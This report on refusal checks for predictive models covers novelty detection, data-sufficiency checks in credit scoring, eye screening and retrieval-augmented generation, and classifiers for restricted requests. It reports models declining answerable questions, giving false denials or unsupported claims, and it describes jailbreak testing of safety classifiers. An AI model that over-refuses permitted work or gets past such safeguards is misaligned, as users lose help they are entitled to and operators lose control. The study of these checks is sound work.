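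Schultz and colleagues tested their density check more widely, on four materials data sets and one artificial data set, with four kinds of predictor. They first compared its results with chemists' judgement. For a model of how radiation makes reactor steel brittle, the check made no errors in separating steels like those in the training data from copper alloys, aluminium alloys and very different steels. It did less well for a model of how impurity atoms move through metals. At the best compromise, the check accepted 80% of the suitable materials, but only 64% of the materials it accepted were suitable. Raising that 64% to 95% meant accepting only 20% of the suitable materials.

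They also asked whether dissimilarity predicted error, counting a prediction as good if it was more accurate than guessing the average. When they grouped cases by dissimilarity, a single cut-off perfectly separated the good groups from the bad ones in 16 of the 20 combinations of data and predictor. Results for individual predictions were weaker than the paper's summary suggests. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations. In seven of the 20, however, the selected cut-off let practically everything through, since it accepted every good prediction and the share of good predictions among those it accepted was the same as in the whole set. Dissimilarity still ranked cases better than chance in all 20 combinations, so it is useful for finding groups with high error rates, but much less useful for judging a single prediction.

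### Refusing in proportion to unfamiliarity

These scores measure how unfamiliar a case is, but they don't establish the point at which using the predictor becomes too risky. A proposal called a conservative classifier derives that threshold from a worst-case argument. Its motivating example is a system that learns from people's judgements about ordinary moral questions and is then asked about remaking the universe. Good average performance on the ordinary questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the new one.

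Let p_train(x) be the probability of case x in the training data and p_test(x) the estimated probability that x is the system's next case. Using the predictor on x incurs an unknown loss c(x), which averages at most 1 over the training distribution. Aborting, for example by asking a person, incurs a loss of k. The system uses the predictor on x with probability π(x), chosen for the worst c whose training average is at most 1.

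The worst arrangement concentrates the whole cost on the cases whose share has grown most since training. If a kind of case makes up 1% of the training data, its cost can be as high as 100 while the average stays at 1. If it makes up 10% of the cases to come, using the predictor on all of them could cost 0.10 × 100 = 10 per case on average. To keep this worst-case cost below a limit d, the system must satisfy p_test(x) · π(x) ≤ d · p_train(x) for every x. It therefore uses the predictor as often as that allows:

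**π(x) = min{1, d · p_train(x) / p_test(x)}**

A case that is impossible under the training distribution is never answered. Adding the cost of aborting gives the worst-case total, and the designer chooses d to make it as small as possible:

**total cost = d + k · E_test[max(0, 1 − d · p_train(x)/p_test(x))]**

Suppose the other 99% of the training data consists of common cases that will make up 90% of future cases, and that k = 10. The best d is then about 0.91. The system always answers the common cases and answers the rarer kind about 9% of the time. Its worst-case loss is 1.82, compared with 10 for either always answering or always aborting.

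The proposal assumes that the system can predict its future cases accurately, which is seldom true. The choice of variables can also make it fail. If each record includes a date, for example, every new case has a date absent from the training data, so the system would reject almost everything. A rule that answers a worrying case 9% of the time, at random, would also be hard to defend to the person who received that answer. Still, the derivation shows that the quantity that matters is the ratio of two probabilities, and the density checks described above estimate only one of them, p_train.

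### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

That omission became obvious with deep generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data and can compute a likelihood for any input. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concludes that likelihood alone cannot identify the training set or inputs like it. The models apparently captured low-level statistics of the images rather than their content.

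This happens partly because, when there are many variables, the point of highest density can be far from typical cases. For example, if 100 independent variables each follow a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where all of them are zero, but a random case almost always lies about 10 units from that point. A density check would therefore rate an all-zero case as the most familiar possible, even though such a case would be extremely unusual.

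A perfect density model can fail to give the best check even with one variable. Li and colleagues consider familiar cases from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from the same distribution centred on 2. The true density falls equally on both sides of 0, so a density check scores −2 and 2 as equally suspicious. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A rule that treats larger values as more suspicious achieves 0.92, but it would fail badly if the unfamiliar cases were centred on −2. The best check therefore depends on the unfamiliar cases, which the designer hasn't seen.

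### What can be learned from familiar cases alone

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines detection as learnable if one algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the lowest achievable error as that data grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given class. The paper proves that no algorithm can do this for the class of all such pairs. Where the two distributions overlap, the right decision about a case depends on how common unfamiliar cases are, and the training data contain no information about that.

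A second theorem shows that detection remains unlearnable even when the distributions do not overlap, if the set of available rules has limited flexibility (a finite "VC dimension") and meets two mild technical conditions. The twenty training points suggest why, since they are consistent both with 50 being a normal value that has not come up yet and with 50 signaling a fault.

The same work gives conditions under which detection is learnable, for example for certain models when the set of possible inputs is finite, but advises against expecting a universal algorithm. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) extends the theory to the measures that benchmarks commonly use and again finds that detection is learnable in some settings and impossible to learn in others.

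Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar cases is not enough to make detection learnable. They prove that it is learnable if every unfamiliar case lies more than some fixed distance τ from the familiar region. The method that works is essentially a nearest-neighbour check that accepts any case within τ of a training example. If the familiar region has a known maximum size, they can also calculate in advance how many examples are enough. They suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have properties like these. However, a deployer rarely knows τ, and the overlap of cats and dogs shows that a network's features may not preserve any gap.

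### Whether unfamiliar means wrong

Li and colleagues go further and argue that most detectors for neural networks measure the wrong thing. Feature-based methods test whether the network represents an input unusually, and confidence-based methods test whether its prediction is uncertain. Neither tests whether the input comes from a different distribution.

Confidence-based scores performed poorly in a benchmark of 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. With each threshold set so that 95% of familiar images would pass, the scores let through more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. They also tended to reject familiar photographs that showed several objects and so had several defensible labels. The scores could barely distinguish these photographs from unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

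To find out how much a better distance formula could achieve, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector has the unfamiliar images to train on. Even with features from the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was still more than five percentage points below perfect on a difficult set. On smaller networks, keeping only the most informative features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the features that worked best for detecting one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others.

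The obvious remedies have drawbacks. One is to train the network to give low-confidence predictions on some unfamiliar images. This improved detection of unfamiliar images on most tests but cut accuracy by more than ten points on familiar objects in altered images, such as noisy ones. Another is to add an "anything else" class. A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

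Li and colleagues raise an objection that may matter more to a deployer than the loss of accuracy. People often want a model to handle scans from another hospital, and merely flagging those scans as different doesn't help. A model can be right about an unfamiliar case, as it was for more than 70% of those from the severe reactor accidents, and wrong about a familiar one.

This criticism has reasonable replies. Schultz and colleagues defined their domain partly by error, so their results directly address whether models predict unfamiliar cases badly. For groups of cases, they usually did. The check measured distance in variables such as an alloy's composition, so it did not depend on the features a network learns. Li and colleagues themselves accept that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection. The criticism is strongest for image classifiers with few classes and weakest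 for models that use tables of well-chosen measurements. In either setting, deployers should test whether a resemblance score predicts errors on their own cases before using it to stop any of them.

### When the training data are out of reach

A bank that builds a chatbot on a supplier's language model usually cannot make these comparisons, because few suppliers release their training data. Even with the data, the comparisons might not help much, because training data drawn from a large part of the public web contains something similar to almost any question.

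The bank can instead compare new questions with those on which it has tested the chatbot. An embedding model, a network that turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, converts every tested question into a list vᵢ and the new question into a list u. The check then finds the closest match:

**similarity(x) = maxᵢ (u · vᵢ) / (‖u‖ ‖vᵢ‖)**

This nearest-neighbour check uses a different reference set. It shows whether the bank has evidence about similar questions, which is arguably more useful than knowing whether the supplier's model was trained on them. Its main weakness is that it can miss small changes of wording that reverse the meaning. "Can I pay into this account early?" and "Can I withdraw from this account early?" may score as close neighbours although their answers differ.

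Perplexity is another substitute. It measures how surprising a model finds a text of T tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

**perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))**

High perplexity can reveal garbled input or an unusual language. But perplexity is calculated from likelihood, so it has the same problem as the house-number example. A meaningless phrase repeated fifty times becomes very predictable and gets a low perplexity. Some suppliers don't return the probabilities needed for the calculation. The bank could compute them with a smaller open model, but the result would show what is familiar to that model, not the supplier's.

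Asking several suppliers' models the same question gives a rough ensemble, but costs several times as much. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they probably learned from much of the same text. Checking the supplier's stated cut-off date for training data is cruder but easy. If the bank changed its fees after that date, the model cannot have learned the new fees in training, so the program should supply them or block the question.

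A deployer that trains a language model further on its own examples has that part of the training data and can apply the ordinary methods to it. Even then, the model's confidence alone is a poor guide to whether a case is familiar. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar examples, confidence-based checks passed more than 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar collection, SNLI, and more than 92% from another, QNLI. A check that stopped 5% of cases at random would have done about as well. Passing the SNLI examples may do little harm, because SNLI uses the same three labels and the model may well answer correctly. The task in QNLI is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, so none of the model's three labels fits.

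## Checking whether there is enough information about the case

A resemblance check would pass a 22-year-old with a six-week credit history, even though the file contains almost no evidence of whether this borrower will repay. A data-sufficiency check is meant to catch such records.

Records fall short in three ways. An input may be missing, such as a blood test that nobody ordered. An input may be of poor quality, such as a blurred photograph or a salary figure from ten years ago. Or every entry may be accurate but the record still not enough to settle the question, as with the young borrower. If a check reports only "insufficient data", the clerk doesn't know whether to ask for a document, repeat a measurement or give up.

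### Which shortages more data can fix

Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, divides a model's error on new cases into bias, variance and irreducible error. Bias comes from a model too simple for the true relationship, and a more complex model can reduce it. Variance comes from the accidents of a particular training sample, and more training data can reduce it. For a numerical prediction measured by squared error, the sum is:

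**expected error at x = bias² + variance + Var(y | x)**

The last term is the irreducible part. It measures how much the true answers differ among cases with identical recorded information x. More records of the same kind let the developer estimate that spread more precisely, but they don't shrink it. A new variable z can:

**Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, z) | x] + Var(E[y | x, z] | x)**

The first term on the right is the variance that remains once z is known, and the second is the variance that z removes. If the default rate among borrowers with files like the 22-year-old's is 50%, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose rent payments split these borrowers into two equal groups, with default rates of 20% and 80%. The variance within each group is then 0.16, and the best guess is wrong 20% of the time instead of 50%. However, the lender needs rent records for past borrowers as well as for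 this applicant, because the model has to learn how rent payments relate to default.

| Shortage | More data about the case | More training data |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input | Usually fixes it | Helps the model manage without the input |
| Poor-quality input | A repeat measurement often fixes it | Helps with mild damage but cannot restore lost detail |
| Complete but undecided | Helps only if it is a new kind of input | Helps only if it includes the new input |

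Some uncertainty will survive any amount of collection. No document can show whether the applicant's employer will close next year.

### How averages hide an empty record

Many predictive models cannot process a missing value, so programmers fill in a substitute, a step called imputation. The most common substitute is that variable's average in the training data.

Filling missing values with training averages turns a completely blank loan application into an average borrower. The filled record passes a range check and has the lowest possible statistical leverage. If 8% of past borrowers defaulted, the model will probably predict a default risk near 8%, and a lender that accepts anyone below 10% will approve the blank application. Partly empty records have the same problem, since each filled gap tends to pull the record towards the centre of the training data. Nearest-neighbour distance is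 sometimes a better check here. In the earlier example with training points at 40 and 60, a missing value becomes 50, which is 10 units from any real case.

The program should count the missing inputs before filling them in, and mark each value it supplies. But a count treats all inputs as equally important, and some missing ones don't affect the decision. The program can find the ones that do by trying many plausible values instead of one average and checking whether the decision changes. Suppose a loan applicant leaves out existing debts, and the average figure gives a default probability of 6%, below the lender's limit of 10%. The program draws 100 debt figures from past applicants with similar ages and incomes, and 25 of the resulting predictions exceed the limit. The clerk should ask about the debts. If all 100 predictions had stayed below the limit, the answer would probably not have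 mattered.

This method assumes that people who leave a question blank resemble those who answer it. Applicants with large debts may have good reason not to mention them, in which case the draws will be too optimistic. A fixed rule that refuses to score an application without a debt figure doesn't depend on that assumption, but it also blocks many applications where the missing figure is harmless.

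### Minimum histories in credit scoring

The main American credit-scoring companies disagree about how strict such a rule should be. According to myFICO's *What are the minimum requirements for a FICO® Score?*, a credit report must show at least one account that is six months old and at least one that a lender has reported on in the past six months. One account can satisfy both conditions. The report must also not list the person as deceased. VantageScore says its competing model, VantageScore 4.0, has neither six-month condition. It would score the 22-year-old, while FICO would not.

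FICO's rule measures how much history there is and how recent it is, without regard to what it shows. Somebody with one six-month-old card passes, and somebody who repaid loans for forty years and then stopped borrowing fails. FICO defends the rule on the ground that models relying on sparse or outdated records predict less reliably, and points out that a looser model can score people before they have made a single payment. It puts about 2.5 million people in the group with accounts that are too new. A further 16.2 million have files with no recent activity, in two very different groups:

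- About 7.4 million have mostly good records but have stopped using credit. Their median age is 73.
- About 8.8 million have lost access to credit, often after financial trouble. Their median age is 43, and FICO estimates that 94% would score 620 or below, too low for many loans.

The 94% figure suggests that a score would not help most of these people to borrow, but it does not show that scores from thin files are unreliable, because a low score can be accurate. To show that they are unreliable, FICO would need to compare default rates among borrowers who have the same score but different amounts of history, which its explanation does not do. If 5% of both groups defaulted, the thin-file score would be as trustworthy as the other.

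VantageScore argues that the conventional rule excludes people who would qualify, including young borrowers and people returning from military service. VantageScore (2022) lists about 37 million people whom its model can score and conventional models cannot, about 13 million of whom score at least 620. These figures also fall short of proof, because they rely on the company's own scores to identify good borrowers. Both companies sell scores, and each benefits if lenders accept its rule.

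Mortgage lenders may eventually supply the missing comparison. According to The Mortgage Reports, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy most conventional American mortgages, announced on 3 September 2026 that every lender they approve could use VantageScore 4.0. The repayment records of newly scored borrowers will take years to accumulate. Meanwhile, FICO recommends adding information from outside the usual credit file, such as phone bills, utility payments and bank-account data. This approach treats a thin file as a problem of missing inputs, and the two companies have fairly similar views on that point.

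Counting the people affected has also been difficult. In 2015 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated that 25.9 million adults had no credit record in December 2010, and that another 19.4 million had a record but no score. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, cut the first number to 13.5 million and raised the second to 29.7 million. The original sample had omitted records containing only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so people with such records seemed to have none. The 2015 report also made a smaller error in the opposite direction by counting files that contained only lenders' enquiries as credit records.

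The total falls only slightly, from 45.3 million to 43.2 million, but the number of people with no file drops by about 12 million, and the number whose file is too thin or too old rises by about 10 million. A looser scoring rule can score only people who have a file, so the 2015 figures understated how many people such a rule might cover. By December 2020, the number with no file had fallen to 7.0 million, and about 25 million more had a file but no score. The CFPB's definition follows one commercial scoring model, which may partly explain why VantageScore's count is much higher.

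### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

The usual problem in credit scoring is missing or old information, while in medical imaging it is more often poor image quality. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described software that looked for signs of eye disease in retinal photographs. Nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand took the photographs of patients with diabetes. In the first six months, the software's strict check on image quality rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as unfit to grade.

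Lighting caused much of the trouble. Pupils widen in the dark, which lets the camera see more of the retina, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken properly. The check also rejected whole images for a little blur or one dark area, even if the predictor could have made a strong prediction from the rest. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see that the eye in the photograph looked healthy.

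The study's protocol sent patients with rejected images to an eye specialist. Some had to travel a long way to a hospital and miss a day's work because of a rejected photograph, without any sign of disease. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for this reason. The developers had presumably regarded rejection as the cautious choice, which it was in terms of accuracy.

The researchers then changed the protocol so that specialists looked at the rejected images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. In a larger Thai study that Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022, retina specialists reviewed every image as a safety measure. Other systems try to get a usable photograph first. IDx-DR, the American screening software, tells the operator straight away if an image is inadequate. In the trial that supported its authorisation, staff retook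 failed photographs and, if necessary, used eye drops to widen the pupils. The software returned a result for about 96% of participants. The trial's setting was too different from the Thai clinics for a direct comparison, but taking a second photograph a minute later is cheaper than a hospital visit.

### Turning input quality into an error estimate

The Thai check gave a yes-or-no result for each image. The uncertainty wrapper, which Michael Kläs and colleagues developed at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, estimates how likely the predictor is to be wrong given the conditions at the time of the reading. It separates three sources of error. Model fit is the error that remains under good conditions, input quality adds the effect of things like rain or a dirty lens, and scope compliance covers use outside the intended application, such as using a German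 traffic-sign reader on American roads.

Kläs gives a good reason for keeping this estimate outside the predictor. Knowing that an image has low resolution doesn't help the predictor recognise the object in it, so training will often discard that information, even though it is very useful for predicting a mistake.

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how the wrapper works. Developers first choose quality factors that a person can understand, such as rainfall or the distance to a pedestrian. For many cases, they record these factors and whether the predictor was right. An algorithm then builds a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is the pedestrian more than 15 metres away?", that sorts cases with similar error rates into final groups called leaves.

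A separate set of cases, which the algorithm did not use to build the tree, supplies the error rate for each leaf. The wrapper reports an upper bound instead of the observed rate, because a leaf with few cases may have looked good by luck. If a leaf contains n independent cases and no errors, one standard bound u at 99% confidence is the solution of:

**(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.01**

The predictor made no mistakes in either leaf, but the bound is still about 2.3% for the leaf with 200 cases and about 8.8% for the leaf with 50. A second component estimates the chance that the case is outside the application scope, for example from GPS coordinates, and the wrapper combines this estimate with the bound.

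The tree is easy to inspect, but its error estimates can differ sharply between nearly identical cases, such as pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes. All five softened the jumps, but they were slower and harder to interpret, and they improved some aspects of the estimates while making others worse. Random forests, which average many trees, looked the most promising.

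*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tests the wrapper on small neural networks that identify types of white blood cell in samples from 100 healthy donors. A laboratory machine shines lasers at roughly 65,000 particles per sample and records how strongly each one glows with several fluorescent markers. For each cell type, a network classifies each particle as belonging to that type or not. The quality factors included the marker readings, how crowded the surrounding region of the plot was, and whether neighbouring particles had received the same label.

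The researchers evaluated the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better. The best version of the wrapper cut the score from 0.00311 to 0.00255 for lymphocytes, the broad family of cells, and from 0.00511 to 0.00429 for natural killer cells, a subtype on which the predictor was less accurate. The extra factors made no difference for B cells and T cells, on which the networks were already very accurate.

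Doctors care more about the proportion of each cell type than about single cells, so the wrapper adds up the error estimates. Suppose a network labels 600 of 1,000 particles as lymphocytes, with an estimated error of 2% each, and the other 400 as not lymphocytes, with an estimated error of 1% each. The lower limit is 600 × 0.98 = 588, and the upper limit is 600 + 400 × 0.01 = 604. The wrapper reports that 58.8% to 60.4% of the particles are lymphocytes.

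The samples with wide ranges tended to be the ones with a real problem, and three of them show why a warning is more useful when it gives a reason. In one, the network was right and the technician's manual labels were less accurate, so the laboratory could accept the prediction. In another, two cell populations overlapped on every marker in use, so checking by hand would not have helped and the laboratory needed a new blood sample or different markers. In the third, the network was wrong and manual checking could have corrected it, but the wrapper's range was too narrow to include the true value.

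Jöckel and colleagues suspect that the narrow range came from treating cells as independent when many come from the same person. The calibration data contained almost 2.3 million particles but only 33 donors. A leaf with 200 error-free particles may represent just a few people, and then the 2.3% bound would be far too low. The researchers also did not build the scope check, since every donor was within scope. All the donors were healthy, so the study cannot show how well the wrapper works on diseased blood.

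### Whether retrieved documents contain the answer

Many organisations use a language model to answer questions from their own documents. A search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, data sufficiency depends on whether those passages contain the answer, but even passages closely related to the question often don't.

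*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking for the name of the famous laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that mistyped addresses and moved pages cause the error is highly relevant but doesn't help name the laboratory, while a passage that mentions room 404 at CERN is enough to answer the question.

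*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned this distinction into a test. A set of passages gives sufficient context for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the passages. The passages must resolve any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille shows that the city is in France.

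The test doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, so a deployer can run it on live questions. However, it also counts passages containing a false answer as sufficient. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested that situation by replacing the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and adding four passages that contained no answer. Instructing small models to abstain did not protect against the false answer. A sufficiency check would not help either, so the deployer has to control the quality of the documents by other means.

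To automate the labelling, Joren and colleagues had people judge whether the passage was sufficient to answer the question in 115 difficult pairs. They then gave the same pairs to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, with instructions to list the facts the question required and look for each one before deciding. Gemini agreed with the human labels 93% of the time with one worked example in the prompt and 87% without it. A smaller model, FLAMe, reached 88%. FLAMe had to process long documents in pieces, and all the pieces together were labelled sufficient if any one of them was, so it could miss an answer whose parts were in different pieces.

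The same 115 cases show how often the models of 2024 gave wrong answers or abstained:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient | Abstained, sufficient | Wrong, insufficient | Abstained, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

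A single answer changes these figures by nearly two percentage points, so small differences mean little. But every model was wrong more often when the passages were insufficient, and sufficient passages did not guarantee a correct answer.

Blocking every answer that lacks sufficient context would discard many correct ones. On larger collections of questions, the leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of such cases. Some of these were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in others the passages supplied one fact and the model already had the rest from training. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in a simple statistical model that predicts errors. At some levels of coverage, this raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 10 percentage points over confidence alone. It made no difference for Gemma on one hard collection,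 where only 18% of its answers were correct to begin with.

### When models abstain, and when they do not

Adding documents to the prompt can make a model less likely to abstain. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% without documents to 52% with them. Some of that drop is desirable, since the documents answered many of the questions. Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying change for Gemma, whose rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no documents to 66.1% with insufficient ones. But the 66.1% covers only the questions for which the search failed, and these may have been harder.

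*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) avoids that problem by testing each model on the same unanswerable questions with and without retrieval. Its 300 questions are about features added to the video game Minecraft after the documents' cut-off date, such as how much protection copper horse armour gives. Across 40 combinations of model and setting, the models correctly abstained an average of 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% with it. Passages about iron and gold armour apparently helped the models to detect that copper was missing. So retrieval does not always encourage guessing, although even with it the models still answered more than 40% of the time when they should have abstained.

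Many of those failures were denials. One model replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item, so it would give no protection. The model had no evidence that the item did not exist, even though its answer looks cautious. A bank's chatbot could make the same mistake about an account launched last week, so deployers should not count such denials as abstentions.

Letting the models request further searches lowered the rate of correct abstention to 46.4% and raised accuracy on answerable questions only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.3%. The additional passages gave the models more material that looked relevant. One model correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then found a passage on Magma Cubes and answered from that. The experiment could not separate the effect of repeated searching from that of longer prompts.

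Google sells a system that searches repeatedly. Rashtchian and Juan (2026) explain in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* that a separate component identifies which part of a request the retrieved documents do not cover and starts a search for it. If a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergies and the first search finds nothing on allergies, the next one looks for terms such as "rashes". The system answered 90.1% of questions correctly in a test that required searching four collections. Every question in that test had a reference answer, so the result shows that the system is good at finding information that exists. A deployer also needs *DeclineCraft*, which measures what happens when the information does not exist.

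*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that models can detect that a question lacks necessary information, continue reasoning and still give a definite answer. Training reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. An outside check can withhold the answer whenever the model's reasoning or a separate rater identifies a missing fact.

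Answers are harder to check when the documents cover only part of the question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested models on such questions. Once the models were told to stay within the material, their main remaining failure was adding an unsupported claim to an otherwise correct answer. A single sufficiency label for the whole question cannot detect that claim, so the check has to compare each claim with the passages.

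Abstention also depends on the conversation before a question. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied that conversation while keeping the documents the same. A user's insistence on a claim raised gpt-oss's abstention rate by 41 percentage points when the evidence was neutral, and a confident earlier reply from the assistant lowered Gemma's by 32 points. The increase for gpt-oss may partly reflect the form of the request, since a model that cannot confirm a claim may reply that it is unable to answer.

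Training a model to abstain more often can also make it decline questions it has enough information to answer. Thakur and colleagues compared a small model with a version its developers had trained to abstain. Correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained version attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Larger and newer models were no better at abstaining, although larger ones gave more accurate answers. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a large Qwen model abstained on 12% of questions for which it had enough information, and smaller models tended to do so more often.

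### Who is refused most

A sufficiency check can apply the same rule to everyone and still refuse some groups much more often, because some people have fewer records. According to FICO's figures, these groups include people new to credit, older people who have stopped borrowing and people recovering from financial trouble. Immigrants often start with an empty American credit file, whatever their credit history elsewhere.

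The CFPB's 2015 report found that about 15% of Black and Hispanic adults had no credit record, compared with about 9% of white and Asian adults. The estimate for all adults has since been corrected from 11.0% to 5.8%, so these group figures cannot all be right. Kambara and Luce did not publish a new breakdown by group, so the size of the corrected gap is unknown.

VantageScore's table suggests what a looser rule would do. Of the people VantageScore can newly score, 38% of white consumers, 33% of Hispanic consumers and 24% of Black consumers reach 620. Many people in every group would therefore get a usable score, but most would go from having no score to having a low one. That could still matter to a lender that treats a low score differently from no score, or to an applicant who wants to know what to improve.

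In eye screening, refusals are more common among older patients, who tend to have smaller pupils and more cataracts, and among patients at clinics without a dark room. A deployer should therefore record refusals by group and by site, along with the reason for each. If one clinic has a high rate, curtains to darken the room may be enough to fix it.

Refusal can also keep a record thin. An applicant refused a loan for lack of a credit history builds no history, and the lender never finds out whether that person would have repaid. The lender can find out by making small loans to a random sample of the people the check would refuse, accepting that some will default.

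## Checking whether a request or answer is in restricted territory

A lender that forbids estimates of which customers are pregnant can enforce the rule for ordinary predictors by never training one to make them. But a language model will attempt almost any request, so its operator needs a check that identifies what a text asks for or reveals.

### What each kind of check can see

Suppose the lender gives its analysts a language model with access to customer records and forbids them to use it to infer pregnancies. The simplest check is a word rule that blocks any text containing "pregnant". It takes almost no computing power, and anyone can inspect it. But it blocks an analyst's question about how to treat a pregnant applicant's maternity pay, and it allows "Which customers have recently started buying folic acid?" Word rules work better for strings with a fixed form, such as account numbers.

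A classifier is a second model trained to judge what text means. Applied to the request, it can catch the folic acid question, but it has to predict what the answer will contain. "Group these customers by recent changes in spending" could produce a harmless report about holidays or a list headed "expecting a baby". A classifier applied to the answer would catch that heading whatever the request was, but it could miss a bare list of forty account numbers returned for the folic acid question, because nothing in the list looks forbidden.

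A classifier that reads the request and the answer together can connect the list with the question. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, calls this an exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then the answer in batches as the model writes it, and can stop the answer partway.

A probe is a small formula that computes a score from a language model's activations instead of from the text. Activations are the thousands of internal numbers the model computes for each token it processes. The operator needs access to them, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks, and has to train a new probe for each new model. The last option is to ask the language model, after it has answered, whether the conversation broke the rules. The user already has the answer by then, so this check can only help the operator decide what to do next.

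Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give illustrative figures for how much computation each kind of check uses, as a percentage of what the main model uses. The real figures depend on confidential details of Anthropic's models. Separate classifiers of four sizes use 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25%, and a simple probe uses about 0.1%. The better probes detected requests about biological weapons more accurately than the 2% classifier and less accurately than the 9% one. A classifier made by retraining only the main model's last layer used about 4% and worked roughly as well as the 25% classifier.

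| Check | What it uses | What it misses | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word rule | Exact characters | Meaning | Almost none |
| Classifier on the request | The request | What the model will answer | 0.6% to 25%, depending on size |
| Classifier on the answer | The answer so far | What the answer refers to | Depends on size and length of answer |
| Exchange classifier | Request and answer | Other conversations | More, if a large classifier reads both |
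| Probe | Activations at each token | Anything the model does not represent | About 0.1% |
| Self-assessment | The finished conversation | The chance to stop the answer | A short instruction and reply |

Checking conversations one at a time can also miss misuse spread over many requests. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of a service that looks for such patterns while customers keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

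### Training a classifier from written rules

The best-documented classifiers for restricted territory are Anthropic's, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers start with a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

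Claude then writes many requests and answers for every category on the list. The developers vary these by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers, and add harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false refusals.

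The allowed categories matter as much as the forbidden ones. A classifier trained only on weapons questions and ordinary chat could learn to stop anything that mentions a chemical, because that would separate the two groups almost perfectly. Training it on pairs such as mustard and mustard gas forces it to learn a narrower distinction. Written rules also make the classifier easier to update, because when the operator adds a category, Claude can generate new examples and the developers can retrain the classifier. How well the rules work depends on the generated examples, though, and the classifier may still flag a harmless question of a kind that Claude didn't generate.

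### The 2025 results

Anthropic tested two versions, and the best-known figures come from different versions. In a two-month test of the first, a prototype, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computation to be practical.

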